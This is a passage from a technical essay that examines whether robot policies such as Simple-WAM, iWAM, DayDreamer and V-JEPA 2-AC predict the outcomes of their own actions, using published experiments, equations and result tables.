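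Results on real robots were similar. On four familiar tasks, the policies with and without future frames scored 87.0 and 87.6, with partial credit for completed steps. When the lighting, background and object layout changed, the scores fell to 68.3 with future frames and 25.2 without them.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a policy must model the future at run time, not only during training. This seems too strong as a claim about robots in general. In their tests, π0.5 predicted no images but scored 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus, higher than any of the world-action models. Unlike the policies in the controlled comparison, it had been pretrained on a large amount of robot data. They acknowledge that their conclusions may not hold for larger models or for models with such pretraining. The comparison does show that, for a policy built on a video generator and trained on few demonstrations, a tie on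 familiar tasks is weak evidence about whether the predictions matter.

### Does a pass over pure noise count as prediction?

The policy that uses future frames normally removes noise from the video in ten steps, running the video network once per step. Zhou and colleagues tested how much of this denoising the policy needed by stopping the video network early and letting the action network continue with the last output it had received. They did this on one LIBERO suite, without retraining.

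With one pass through the video network instead of ten, the policy still beat the one without future frames by 26 points in altered scenes and by 90 points on tasks it had seen only in video. In that pass, the network received the future frames as pure noise. The other nine passes never added more than 1.8 points.

Zhou and colleagues built Simple-WAM around this result. Simple-WAM runs its video network once per chunk, over the current image and a set of pure-noise future frames, and the action network uses the resulting activations throughout. The future frames are also pure noise in half of its training examples. Simple-WAM scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, about 12 points more than the policy that generates the whole video, and took 75 milliseconds per chunk instead of 287. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an altered camera image corrupts a generated video but not pure noise.

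Simple-WAM never produces a picture of the future, so it may seem odd to say that it predicts one. But its single pass, like the one in the first Video Prediction Policy, amounts to a forecast of the average future, and the training loss shows why. Let y be the actual future, ε the noise, and τ the noise level, which here runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives (1 − τ)y + τε and has to output the velocity ε − y. At τ = 1, its input is just ε, which contains no information about y. Since the loss is a squared error, the best output u is the noise minus the average future, given the current observation o:

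u = ε − E[y|o], and therefore ε − u = E[y|o].

Subtracting the network's best output from the noise would recover the average future. For example, the pixel beside the cup has an average value of 0.3 because the gripper covers it in 70% of possible futures. If the noise there is −1, the best output is −1 − 0.3 = −1.3, and the subtraction gives −1 − (−1.3) = 0.3. A video network that has learned its task well therefore computes a blurred forecast in one pass, like the frames GR-1 predicts, even though the program never does the subtraction.

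On the strict reading of AE-2, a prediction doesn't have to be a picture, so the noise pass can reasonably count as one. The prediction is passive, however, because the pass ends before the action network has produced an action. There is also some doubt about what information the action network gets from the pass, because it uses activations from inside the video network rather than the final output, and nobody has used a probe to check whether these activations encode the average future.

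Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues makes it less likely that the extra positions help merely by adding computation. In place of the noise that the action network reads from, they used zeros or learned values, while training the video network as usual. The success rate on tasks seen only in video fell from 97.2% to about 10%. The benefit seems to depend on giving the video network the kind of input it learned to predict from.

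The noise carries no information about the scene, so the network works out the average future from the current image and the instruction. Fast-WAM also receives both. The noise pass helps by putting what the video network has learned into a form the action network can use.

### iWAM and the problem of the average future

An average of the possible futures can be a poor guide when they differ widely. If half of the demonstrators go around a bowl to the left and half to the right, the blurred forecast shows both paths and doesn't help the robot choose. Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) studied this in *iWAM* with DROID, a collection of about 95,000 robot recordings from 564 scenes. In simulated scenes that the policies had not trained on, Fast-WAM succeeded 9.2% of the time, and a policy that generated the future first succeeded 96.7%. On a real robot, the rates were 13.3% and 80.0%.

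They also tried training an action network on activations from a single pass over random noise, much as Simple-WAM does. On perturbed LIBERO tasks, this worked about as well as generating the future, but with DROID it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even less often than Fast-WAM.

Part of the researchers' explanation is that one pass gives only the average. The other part is that running the video generator to completion would create a mismatch in training, because each sample of noise would lead to one particular future. A random sample might produce a video of the gripper going left while the recorded actions go right, so the action network would learn to ignore the video. When the researchers trained the action network on finished videos from random noise, it still fitted the recorded actions poorly.

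iWAM deals with both problems. Its video network learns to jump in one step from noise to the matching future, and also from a future back to the noise that would have produced it. During training, the program takes the future from the recording, finds its noise, and runs the network once from that noise towards the future. The action network reads the activations from this second jump and learns to output the recorded actions. At run time there is no recorded future, so the program starts from random noise and runs the network once.

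iWAM succeeded 93.3% of the time in the DROID simulation. On the real robot, a version with a faster action network reached 85.0%, and it was about six times quicker than the policy that generated the future. Kapoor and colleagues infer that a robot needs enough information to identify one kind of future, such as going left, but doesn't need the finished video.

The two methods train differently, which may help explain why this result seems to conflict with Simple-WAM's success. In half of Simple-WAM's training examples, the action network reads a partly noised version of the real future, which matches the recorded actions. When Zhou and colleagues trained with only pure noise, the average over three tests fell from 94.2% to 88.6%. DROID's recordings are also much more varied than LIBERO's, and nobody has tested Simple-WAM on them.

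iWAM has a better claim than Simple-WAM to be predicting something in particular, but what selects its future is a random number. A different sample of noise could lead it to expect a different approach to the bowl, and it would then generate actions to match. Nothing in this process asks what some other action would lead to.

### One imagined frame every three seconds

*GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) argues that a scene barely changes during one chunk of actions, so predicting only that far ahead is of little use. Its policy generates an actual future frame, but only occasionally. It predicts a compressed image of the scene about three seconds ahead and uses it for about four chunks of 0.8 seconds each. On a real robot, it prepares the next image in the background. The action network also receives the time left until the moment shown in the image.

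On RoboCasa's simulated kitchen tasks, a version with the same video training but no imagined frame succeeded 64.4% of the time. Adding the frame raised the success rate to 71.5%, and reading the frame from several layers of the network raised it to 72.2%. Two repeat training runs gave 71.4% and 71.2%, so the gain is probably not due to a lucky run.

To check whether the trained policy was using the frame, Wang and colleagues set it to zero, and success fell to 61.6%. As with PLaW-VLA, some of that drop comes from removing an input the policy had learned to rely on, so the 64.4% is the better baseline for measuring the frame's benefit. When they kept the correct frame but gave the policy the wrong time remaining until it, success fell almost as far, to 61.8%, so the policy apparently uses the frame as a goal to reach by a certain time.

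Image quality hardly mattered. The success rate was 71.2% with an image generated in one step and 69.8% with one generated in 30. How far ahead the image was set mattered more, as success rose from 66.3% with a frame 1.4 seconds ahead to 71.6% with one 3 seconds ahead. This makes sense if the image helps mainly by showing where the robot should go.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, found a similar pattern in where failures occurred. They ran five real tasks 100 times each with a policy that used imagined futures, and compared it with a version whose actions had no access to them. The version without access had a larger share of its failures while searching for or approaching an object, while the policy that used imagined futures had a larger share during contact, such as grasping and placing. These are shares of failures rather than failure rates, so they don't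 show how many failures the imagined futures prevented at each stage.

Even so, the pattern is informative about AE-2. A forward model should be especially useful during contact, when the result depends closely on how the gripper touches the object. If imagined futures help mostly before contact, the robot may be using them more as goals than as forecasts of what its movements will do.

### Using a future and making it depend on the action

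The dispute between Fast-WAM and its critics is about whether a predicted future affects the action at run time. AE-2 also requires that the prediction depend on the action, and a policy can meet either condition without the other. *Fast-WAM* describes the usual way of using a future with a formula that can be written as

p(a|o) = Σᵥ p(v|o) p(a|o,v),

where v is a possible future video and the sum runs over all of them. The policy predicts a video and then finds an action to fit. If every part were perfect, this would give exactly the same distribution over actions as predicting them directly, which is what Fast-WAM does. Both would imitate the demonstrators. The predicted video may make that distribution easier to learn or to extend to new scenes, but it isn't a way of finding better actions than the demonstrators took.

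A planner with a forward model can look for better actions. It can choose the action with the highest

Σₒ′ p(o'|o,a) V(o'),

where V is the value of a predicted observation. In the example of slow and fast grasps, a perfect imitator would grasp fast as often as the operators did, whether or not it imagined the result first. A planner would always choose the more reliable slow grasp.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes using a future as an "observational latent variable" (an unobserved quantity that the policy infers on the way to an action) from using action-conditioned futures to find the best action. It also notes that a policy of the first kind can benefit from video pretraining even if the final aim is only to reproduce behaviour.

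More flexible designs don't necessarily close this gap. *Bind-WAM* (2026) lets a policy decide when to imagine, but the decision depends on uncertainty about which object the instruction refers to, not about what an action would do. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) drops future video at run time and generates compact codes for the intended changes together with the actions. The codes and actions should fit each other, as DreamZero's video and actions do, but this doesn't let the robot predict what a different action would lead to.

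By contrast, the navigation model *FutureNav* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) learns to predict the result of a given action, but normally acts without making that prediction.

| System | Does a predicted future affect the action at run time? | Does that future depend on a candidate action? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | No | No |
| Fast-WAM-IDM | Yes | No |
| Fast-WAM-Joint | Yes | Possibly, on the action it generates alongside |
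| Simple-WAM | Yes, if the noise pass counts | No |
| iWAM | Yes, through activations for one future | No |
| GlanceWAM | Yes | No |
| FutureNav, default mode | No | Yes, but only in training |
| Cosmos Policy, planning mode | Yes | Yes |

Fast-WAM-Joint is hard to classify because video and actions can exchange information while the network removes noise from both. The video may therefore depend partly on the action being generated, but the policy doesn't compare it with the future that any other action would lead to. In the policy Zhou and colleagues describe, the video network receives no actions.

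The large gains from future frames therefore show that passive prediction can be useful at run time, especially in unfamiliar conditions, but not that robots benefit from a forward model. None of these comparisons kept the run-time use of a predicted future fixed and changed only whether the prediction depended on the action.

### FutureNav leaves its forward model behind

FutureNav follows instructions to navigate buildings, choosing among four actions: move forward, turn left, turn right and stop. Its main vision-language model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, receives a history of camera images and outputs the next action as text. A separate, frozen network supplies information about the scene's three-dimensional layout.

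During training, three small networks called heads attach to the vision-language model. The inverse head infers which action led from the previous image to the current one. The forward head takes one vector of activations for the current observation and another for the action, and predicts the layout features of the next image:

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(h_obs, h_act).

The future head predicts the same features without an action input. FutureNav therefore trains a forward model and a passive predictor together. The forward head's task closely resembles the panning camera example, since turning left and turning right shift the view in opposite directions.

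Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model with different heads and tested them on 1,839 simulated routes in unfamiliar buildings.

| Training objectives | Routes completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 50.1 |
| Actions and inverse head | 50.8 |
| Actions and future head | 51.6 |
| Actions and forward head | 53.0 |
| All four | 55.1 |

The robot acted without the extra heads in these tests, so any benefit came through the weights of the vision-language model. Each head adds an auxiliary loss, as GR-1's frame prediction does. The forward head helped most, which suggests that learning the effects of actions can improve a policy more than passive prediction does. But it beat the future head by only 1.4 percentage points, or about 26 routes, which differences between training runs could explain. The two heads also read from different positions in the vision-language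 model, so they differ in more than the action.

It is also unclear how much the forward head relies on the action. Its action vector comes from a position in the network that can also use the images and the instruction. These often determine what an expert would do next, so the head might predict the expert's next view while using the action very little. A simple check would be to give the head the same images but replace "turn left" with "turn right".

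Even if the forward head passes that check, FutureNav in its default mode fails the strict reading of AE-2, because the head doesn't run and so can't compute an expectation. The vision-language model may still contain some of what the head helped it learn. But the head reads two vectors, one for the observation and one for the action. The network computes the observation vector before it chooses an action and the action vector afterwards, so a prediction that needs both would come too late to guide that choice.

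On the permissive reading, FutureNav has practical know-how about moving through buildings, and the forward objective may have improved it. O'Regan and Noë would also want it to detect when the usual relation between movement and view breaks down. If someone swapped the robot's controls so that "turn left" turned it right, the forward head could detect the change at the first turn, because the next view would differ sharply from its prediction. With the head switched off, the policy might eventually correct its course, but nothing in its design compares the view it receives with the one the command should have produced.

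Zhang and colleagues say that users can switch the heads back on for look-ahead. There are only four actions to compare, so this would take four small calculations per step, plus a way to score the predicted views. However, their main results come from the policy alone.

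## DayDreamer and V-JEPA 2-AC, which predict the outcome of a chosen action

FutureNav's policy can run without its forward head because the policy takes no input from that head. In *DayDreamer*, by contrast, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained robots whose policies can't act without the network that makes the predictions. They ran Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method that had done well in video games and simulated tasks, on four physical robots: a four-legged walker, two arms and a small wheeled robot. All four learned without a simulator or demonstrations.

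### How DayDreamer estimates its state

DayDreamer's world model summarises the robot's situation in a compact code called the state, s. At each time step t, the robot has its previous state, its previous action a and a new set of sensor readings x. The world model contains two networks that can produce the new state, and a third network, the actor, chooses the next action:

predicted state: ŝₜ ~ dyn(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

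corrected state: sₜ ~ enc(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, xₜ)

next action: aₜ ~ π(sₜ)

The first line is a forward model because it takes a state and an action and gives a distribution over the next state. The second line does the same but also uses the new readings. Wu and colleagues liken this structure to a Kalman filter. Butlin and colleagues' one good example of a forward model in use also included a Kalman filter.

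The panning camera shows why this counts as use in perception. Suppose the cup is 30 pixels right of centre and the robot turns 3 degrees right. The forward model predicts that the cup will be at the centre, or 0. The next image is blurry and suggests a position of +8. A filter that weights the prediction and the image equally would put the cup at +4. If the robot had turned only 1 degree, the prediction would have been +20, and the filter would have put the cup at +14. The image is the same in both cases, but the robot's estimate depends on how far it turned.

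DayDreamer's encoder learns how to combine its inputs, so it doesn't have to perform this particular calculation. It also doesn't need the predicted state as a finished output. But before the network uses the new readings, it updates an internal memory from the previous state and action, and the forward model predicts from this memory. The information behind the prediction therefore feeds into the state estimate at every step.

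The actor learned beforehand from sequences of up to 16 steps that the forward model generated without any sensor readings, and it doesn't compare possible actions while the robot is moving. The program can generate about 16,000 of these sequences at once, so the robot gets far more imagined practice than real practice. Using the forward model in training doesn't satisfy the strict reading of AE-2, but the state estimate seems to, since it is computed while the robot works and determines what the actor does.

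The trained encoder may make little use of the previous action. The walking robot's sensors measure its joint angles, orientation and rates of rotation, which together capture most of its current state, so an encoder for this robot could do well by relying on those readings and largely ignoring its other inputs.

The wheeled robot gives a better reason to think the action matters. It is symmetrical, and its only input is an image from above, so a single image doesn't show which way it is facing. Wu and colleagues say that it has to infer its heading from past images. But even two images may not be enough, because a robot that has moved left could be facing left and driving forwards, or facing right and reversing. The command it sent would usually show which, so the robot could infer its heading by relating its commands to the images that followed.

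After two hours, this robot drove reliably to its goal and stayed near it. But a model-free method, DrQv2, did about as well, so the task can't have required a learned forward model. A direct test would be to feed the encoder a false record of the last command and check whether the estimated heading reverses.

### An hour of practice, then a pole

The four-legged robot started on its back. Within five minutes of practice it could roll over, and 20 minutes later it could stand. After about an hour it walked forward at the target speed. A model-free method with the same amount of experience learned to roll over but not to stand or walk.

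However, learning speed is weak evidence about AE-2, because a robot can learn to walk even faster than DayDreamer's without using a forward model for practice. The news item *a new method rapidly trains robots in the real world* describes a later method that taught the same type of robot to walk in about 20 minutes. Its speed came largely from updating the critic, the network that estimates future reward, 20 times per movement.

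Once the robot could walk, the researchers repeatedly knocked it over with a large pole. Within ten minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to roll quickly back onto its feet after hard ones. Both the world model and the actor were still learning, so the robot improved through changes to their weights. This resembles the gradual correction that Blakemore and colleagues propose for phantom limbs more than the immediate recognition of a push.

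The robot may also have recognised pushes immediately, because the encoder receives both the last command and the new sensor readings, and a push moves the body in a way that the command doesn't explain. But the researchers didn't measure whether the state estimate distinguished a push from a stumble, or repeat the test with learning switched off.

A different kind of external change, in lighting, affected a robot arm near a window. The arm had learned to pick up a soft object after sunset. When bright light fell across the scene at sunrise, its performance dropped sharply and took about five hours of further learning to recover. An ideal observer would have attributed the light to the world at once, since no arm movement could have caused it, and continued the task. DayDreamer's encoder evidently could not do this with images so unlike those it had trained on.

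The forward model's imagined sequences also contained mistakes. When Wu and colleagues converted some of them back into images, an orange ball lying still in a bin turned green. AE-2 doesn't require a complete or flawless model, so such errors don't count against DayDreamer.

### PredVLA can revise its record of its own commands

PredVLA, the very small policy described earlier, relies more on prediction in perception than DayDreamer does. DayDreamer's encoder receives sensor readings directly, whereas in PredVLA sensor readings can change the policy's state only if they differ from what it predicted. Whether this satisfies AE-2 depends on whether the predictions account for the action, which they do only in part.

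The visual prediction has an explicit input for the action. At each step, the part of the network that predicts vision receives

W₁âₜ₋₁ + W₂q̂ₜ₋₁,

where â is the policy's own last action, q̂ is the joint position it predicted, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. Changing â would change the visual prediction unless training had made W₁ negligible. The joint prediction has no such input. The network computes it from the same internal state as the action, so an experimenter who swapped the outgoing command for another would leave it unchanged.

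To correct the policy's state, Sawada and Kasahara's program adjusts the policy's hidden variables and then regenerates the policy's states over the last 40 steps. The past actions in the formula are outputs of those states, so they seem to change too.

Suppose the policy commands the hand to move left and someone holds the arm still. The joint readings show no movement, so the program searches for a recent history that fits them better. A history in which the policy never commanded the movement might fit well. A penalty on large adjustments limits this rewriting, but it doesn't specifically protect the record of commands. An efference copy is useful for detecting interference because it stays the same when sensory readings conflict with it, but PredVLA's version can apparently drift to match them.

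The ablations also suggest that the action input contributes only a little. When Sawada and Kasahara took a version without hidden variables and replaced its sensory prediction with direct sensor input, success fell from 63.9% to 11.6%, a much larger drop than removing the efference copy caused. So a network this small benefits greatly from learning to predict, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on feeding the action into the visual prediction.

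On one of the three test suites, which varies the objects, ignoring errors in the joint prediction lowered success by 14 points, while ignoring errors in the visual prediction lowered it by 3. Replacing a quarter of the joint readings with readings from an unrelated episode lowered success on that suite by about 50 points. Replacing half of the images lowered success by less than 5 points on any of the three suites. At least on the suite that varies the objects, the policy relies less on the visual prediction than on the joint one, even though the visual prediction more clearly depends on its actions.

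PredVLA probably still meets the strict reading, since its visual prediction can vary with the action and prediction errors change the policy's state. But it is a less convincing example than its design first suggests. DayDreamer is a clearer one because it keeps the action it took as a fixed input.

### V-JEPA 2-AC searches for the action that leads to a goal

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) puts DayDreamer among "explicit latent world models" and V-JEPA 2 among "implicit predictive models". For AE-2, the difference in what the forward model is used for matters more. At Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) built a forward model that a robot uses to choose its actions.

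Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and trained the network to predict features of the hidden parts from the visible ones. This prediction was passive, and they note that it doesn't directly take the effects of an agent's actions into account.

They then froze the encoder and trained a separate predictor of 300 million parameters, called V-JEPA 2-AC, where AC stands for "action-conditioned". It learned from less than 62 hours of DROID's robot recordings. These included failed attempts, and the training used no labels for tasks or success. Given the features of the current image, the position of the robot's hand and an action, the predictor has to output the features of the image a quarter of a second later. The main loss is

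L = average of ‖P(actions, hand positions and features so far) − E(next image)‖₁,

where P is the predictor, E is the frozen encoder and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. A second loss makes the predictor take two steps in a row, with its own first prediction as the input for the second. This prepares it for planning, when it has no real image of the intermediate step.

The "action" in this training is the change in the hand's position, orientation and grip between one frame and the next, which the researchers computed from the recordings. It is not quite a motor command. In the terms used earlier for human video, V-JEPA 2-AC learned p(o'|o,m), the effect of a movement m on the scene, and an ordinary controller handles the step from command to movement. If a table had blocked the hand in a recording, the action would have been zero, whatever the operator was trying to do. The predictor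 therefore had no examples of commands that failed to move the arm.

To use the predictor, a person supplies an image of the goal, such as the cup in the gripper. The program looks for the action sequence that minimises

E(a₁…a_T) = ‖P(a₁…a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁,

where s is the hand's position, z the features of the current image, z_goal the features of the goal image and T the number of steps to look ahead.

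If the panning camera worked this way, the goal image might show the cup in the centre. With the cup at +30 pixels, its predicted positions after turns of 1, 3 and 5 degrees would be +20, 0 and −20, so the robot would turn 3 degrees. The arm's actions have seven continuous dimensions, so the program can't try them all. It samples 800 candidates at random, keeps the best few, samples again around those and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and starts the search again.

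In the timed tests, V-JEPA 2-AC predicted only one step ahead and took 16 seconds to choose each action. A version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator that takes actions as input took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates, because it had to generate video for each. The Cosmos model never picked up and placed an object successfully.

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID. They compared it with Octo, a policy they trained further on DROID by behaviour cloning. Both models were given goal images. Each figure below is an average over 20 attempts.

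| Success rate (%) | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75 | 15 |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

The two systems differ in their encoders, training and data as well as in the forward model, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap is due to prediction. V-JEPA 2-AC also needed intermediate goal images for the longer pick-and-place tasks. One showed the object in the gripper and the other showed it near its destination, and the program switched between goals after a set number of steps.

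Assran and colleagues also kept the starting image fixed and varied the action. In one reaching task, the correct movement was 10 centimetres to one side. The predicted distance to the goal changed with the action, and was lowest for a movement of about 5 centimetres in the correct direction. Replanning makes this error fairly harmless, because the robot takes a new image after the first 5 centimetres and moves again. Broader tests are needed to show whether the predictions remain correct for more unusual actions.

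### Use in perception and use in control

DayDreamer and V-JEPA 2-AC both contain forward models that affect what the robot does. A false record of the robot's last action could make DayDreamer's state estimate wrong, because the encoder combines that action with the new sensor readings. The same false record would not affect V-JEPA 2-AC's planner, at least as its formula is written, because each search starts from only the current image and hand position.

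If an experimenter swapped the predicted outcomes of two candidate actions, V-JEPA 2-AC would choose the wrong one, but DayDreamer's actor would act as before because it never compares candidates. AE-2 requires use in perception or control, so either kind of use could be enough.

V-JEPA 2-AC does little to distinguish changes caused by its own actions from external ones. It predicts the features of the image that will follow each action. Subtracting this prediction from the new image's actual features would show whether something unexpected had happened, but the program discards the prediction. If someone pushes the arm between steps, the next search starts from wherever the arm ended up.

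Butlin and colleagues don't count AlphaGo's planning as control, so V-JEPA 2-AC's search must be more than planning to qualify. One reason to think it is: after each movement, which is at most about 13 centimetres, the program takes a new image and corrects the reach. In the reaching tests, the hand got closer to its target at each step and came within 4 centimetres of it.

The arm stands still for 16 seconds between movements, unlike a person adjusting a reach, but I don't think slowness alone should exclude V-JEPA 2-AC. AE-2 concerns which computations a system performs, and a computer a hundred times faster could run the same search in 0.16 seconds. The robot would then appear to steer its arm almost continuously. V-JEPA 2-AC is at least closer to motor control than the planning mode of Cosmos Policy, in which the robot moves for two seconds without new images.

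### When the camera moves

The predictor has to infer from the image how the robot's directions correspond to directions in the image. A movement to the robot's left appears as a movement to the right if the camera faces the robot, and to the left if the camera is behind it. The robot's base would usually show which case applies, but it is often out of view. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to errors. They tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well in all their experiments.

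This is a significant weakness in a system meant to model how its movements change its input. O'Regan and Noë would want it to detect when its movements no longer change the input in the usual way. The robot should be able to work out which way the camera is facing from one or two movements, by comparing what it did with what it then saw. The predictor was trained on sequences of past actions and images, so it may have learned to make this inference. But the planner gives it only the current image and hand position, without the previous step it would need to detect an error, so a robot with a badly placed camera could make the same mistake at every step.

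DayDreamer has an advantage here because its state retains information from earlier actions and images, and its world model can keep learning. It would probably need hours of practice to adapt to a very different view, as it did after sunrise.

### Why a perfect forward model can still choose badly

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) found that V-JEPA 2-AC needs intermediate images only partly because its predictions become unreliable after a few steps. They trained small predictors on five frozen encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1, and tested them in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

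The first test compared an expert's next five steps, starting from a moment in a demonstration, with 100 random alternatives. The predictor predicted the result of each option, and the program scored each result by how close it came to an image from later in the demonstration. The expert's actions reliably ranked near the top when that image was five to ten steps ahead, but often didn't when it was 20 steps ahead. Experts need 16 to 53 steps to finish these tasks. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but could not plan any further ahead.

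Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, which makes no errors, and scored each outcome by the true positions of the hand and objects. The robot succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead. When the target was 20 steps ahead and the simulator still predicted only five, the robot succeeded 41% of the time, almost the same as the 40% it achieved with the learned predictor.

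The problem is that the planner chooses whichever action brings the arm closest to the goal. Suppose a gripper is 30 centimetres from a cup, with a 20-centimetre box in the way, and moves 4 centimetres per step. Going straight ahead brings it 8 centimetres closer before it hits the box, while rising to clear the box takes it farther from the cup. A planner that looks five steps ahead will push against the box, even if it predicts both outcomes perfectly. Going up, across and down takes 18 steps, so a planner that looks at least that far ahead can predict that the detour works.

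Longer imagined sequences helped in practice. The researchers gave the planner a picture of the finished task and compared several ways of using V-JEPA 2.1.

| Planning method | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Imagine 5 steps, no new images after the first | 23 |
| Imagine 5 steps, new image after every step | 30 |
| Imagine 30 steps, new images, same total computation | 47 |
| Imagine 30 steps, new images, six times the computation | 52 |
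| Imagine 5 steps, new images, expert's target 5 steps ahead | 76 |

The result in the last row depends on the forward model as well as the expert's help. In an earlier comparison on fewer tasks, a planner with the same kind of nearby targets but an untrained predictor succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Alrasheed and colleagues also tested the released V-JEPA 2-AC on recordings from a different robot. The model favoured the recorded action when the target was one step ahead, but did little better than chance when it was ten steps ahead. The ten-step result is hard to interpret because the program again predicted only five steps, and the robot was unfamiliar to the model.

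The simulator experiment is the most useful for AE-2 because it separates having a forward model from using it to choose good actions. A robot that pushes against a box may have an excellent forward model but a poor way of scoring the outcomes it predicts. Success or failure at a task is therefore weak evidence of whether a robot has a forward model.

In the same study, the researchers also withheld new images for several steps, and the planner continued from its own predicted states. On four tasks similar to those in its training, it still succeeded more than 90% of the time with ten steps between images. The success rate of a version of π0 that carried out its action chunks without new images stayed below 30%. The comparison isn't fair, because the planner had an expert's intermediate targets and π0 did not. But the planner's results show that the forward model tracked the scene well enough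 for the planner to act between images.

### Does π0 gain a forward model from a second network?

Alrasheed and colleagues finally combined the two approaches. At each step, π0 proposed eight action chunks. V-JEPA 2.1 with its trained predictor simulated the first ten actions of each, and the program chose the chunk whose simulated outcome was closest to a target image. The robot carried out two actions from that chunk, took a new image and repeated the process.

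This raised success across 16 tasks from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. On one assembly task, successes rose from 5 to 15 out of 20 attempts. With an untrained predictor, the robot did worse than with π0 alone, so the gain came from what the predictor had learned about the effects of actions. On the seven tasks where π0 had clear room to improve, the trained predictor achieved 82% of the gain that the simulator achieved in the same role.

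The target images came from an expert who had just done the same task from the same starting position. A robot in somebody's kitchen would have no such recording. The expert's images may also explain why the method worked better than ranking Cosmos Policy's proposals by their estimated value, which made almost no difference. It is much easier to decide which outcome is best with a picture of where an expert would be five steps later.

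Selection is also limited because picking one of eight proposals conveys at most three bits of information per decision. If all eight are poor, the predictor can only choose the least bad. On four tasks with new objects or movements, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 6.2%.

It is debatable whether π0 now has a forward model. One view is that joining a VLA to a separate predictor does not give the VLA itself a forward model, because π0's weights are unchanged, it receives none of the predictions, and it would propose the same eight chunks from the same image with the predictor switched off.

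AE-2, however, concerns how a system's outputs affect its inputs, and π0's proposals are no longer the robot's outputs. Seven of the eight never reach the motors, so what the camera shows next depends on which proposal is chosen. π0, the predictor and the program that chooses together form the system that acts on the world, and this combined system models the effects of its outputs and uses that model in control. It shouldn't matter that π0 didn't learn the model itself, just as it didn't matter that an engineer wrote VLASH's equation by hand.

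Requiring the policy and the forward model to be one network would also exclude DayDreamer. Its actor is a separate network that maps a state to an action, and training the actor doesn't change the world model. But DayDreamer is more tightly integrated, because its actor's only input is the state that the world model provides, while π0 can run on its own.

Counting the whole combination could include too much. If a person watched a simulation of every proposed action and approved one, we would hardly say that the robot had a forward model. A reasonable rule would be to count whatever runs automatically in every cycle between the sensors and the motors. That includes V-JEPA 2.1 and its predictor in this experiment, and the world model in CheckVLA. It excludes the expert, but the expert supplies goals rather than predictions.

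The combined system therefore has a good case on the strict reading because it uses predictions in control, but the case for π0 alone is unchanged. The predictor adds nothing to perception, because π0 interprets each image without its help and the program doesn't compare the chosen prediction with the next image. Since a developer can add or remove the predictor without retraining π0, an assessment of such a robot has to specify which programs were running as well as which VLA it used.

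## Tests that change the action and check the prediction

Assran and colleagues kept one starting image and varied the action, a test that can reveal a forward model. Developers more often report how well a model predicts recorded episodes. Scenes in these episodes change slowly and demonstrators repeat the same actions, so a model can predict them well while making almost no use of its action input.

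A standard result about variance gives the cost of ignoring the action. With squared error, the best predictor without the action is worse than the best one with it by

E[Var(E[o'|o,a] | o)],

which measures how much the expected outcome varies across the actions that the demonstrators took in the same situation. If they always did the same thing, it is zero.

Suppose the panning camera turned 3 degrees to the right in 95% of the recordings and 2 degrees to the right in the rest, shifting a stationary wall by −30 or −20 pixels. A predictor that ignores the action does best by always predicting the average shift, −29.5 pixels. Its typical (root-mean-square) error is only 2.2 pixels, which an engineer might attribute to image noise. But if the camera turned 3 degrees to the left, the wall would shift by +30 pixels and the prediction would be off by 59.5.

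### Measuring the response to a changed action

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose measuring how well a model predicts the difference that a change in the action makes. A simulator carries out a sequence of actions, returns to the same starting state, and repeats the sequence with the first action changed. If Δ is the true difference between the two outcomes and Δ̂ is the difference the model predicts, the action-perturbation error is

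AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖.

For example, suppose turning the camera 3 degrees shifts the wall by −30 pixels and turning it 4 degrees shifts it by −40, a difference of −10. A model that predicts −25 and −35 is wrong by 5 pixels both times, but it gets the difference right, so its AP is 0. A passive predictor that gives −30 both times is perfect for the first turn, but its AP is |0 − (−10)|/10 = 1. A model that predicts −30 and −55 overestimates the difference, and its AP is |−25 − (−10)|/10 = 1.5. A score above 1 is worse than predicting no change. GR-1's predicted frames can't respond to a substituted action, so their AP must be exactly 1.

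Gaggar and colleagues applied the measure to TD-MPC2, a published reinforcement learning agent that plans with a learned world model. They retrained only the network that predicts the agent's next internal state. One version learned from expert demonstrations, another from demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, and a third from movements spread evenly over the workspace. Each version trained on 100,000 interactions. The test used 34,400 changed actions on each of two simulated tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg into a box. The table shows the results five steps after a change of the standard size.

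| Training data | Push: position error | Push: AP | Peg: position error | Peg: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Noisy demonstrations | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Uniform coverage | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |
| Best possible score | – | 0.37 | – | 0.19 |

The best possible score isn't 0 because the linear probe that converts the model's internal states into positions makes some errors itself.

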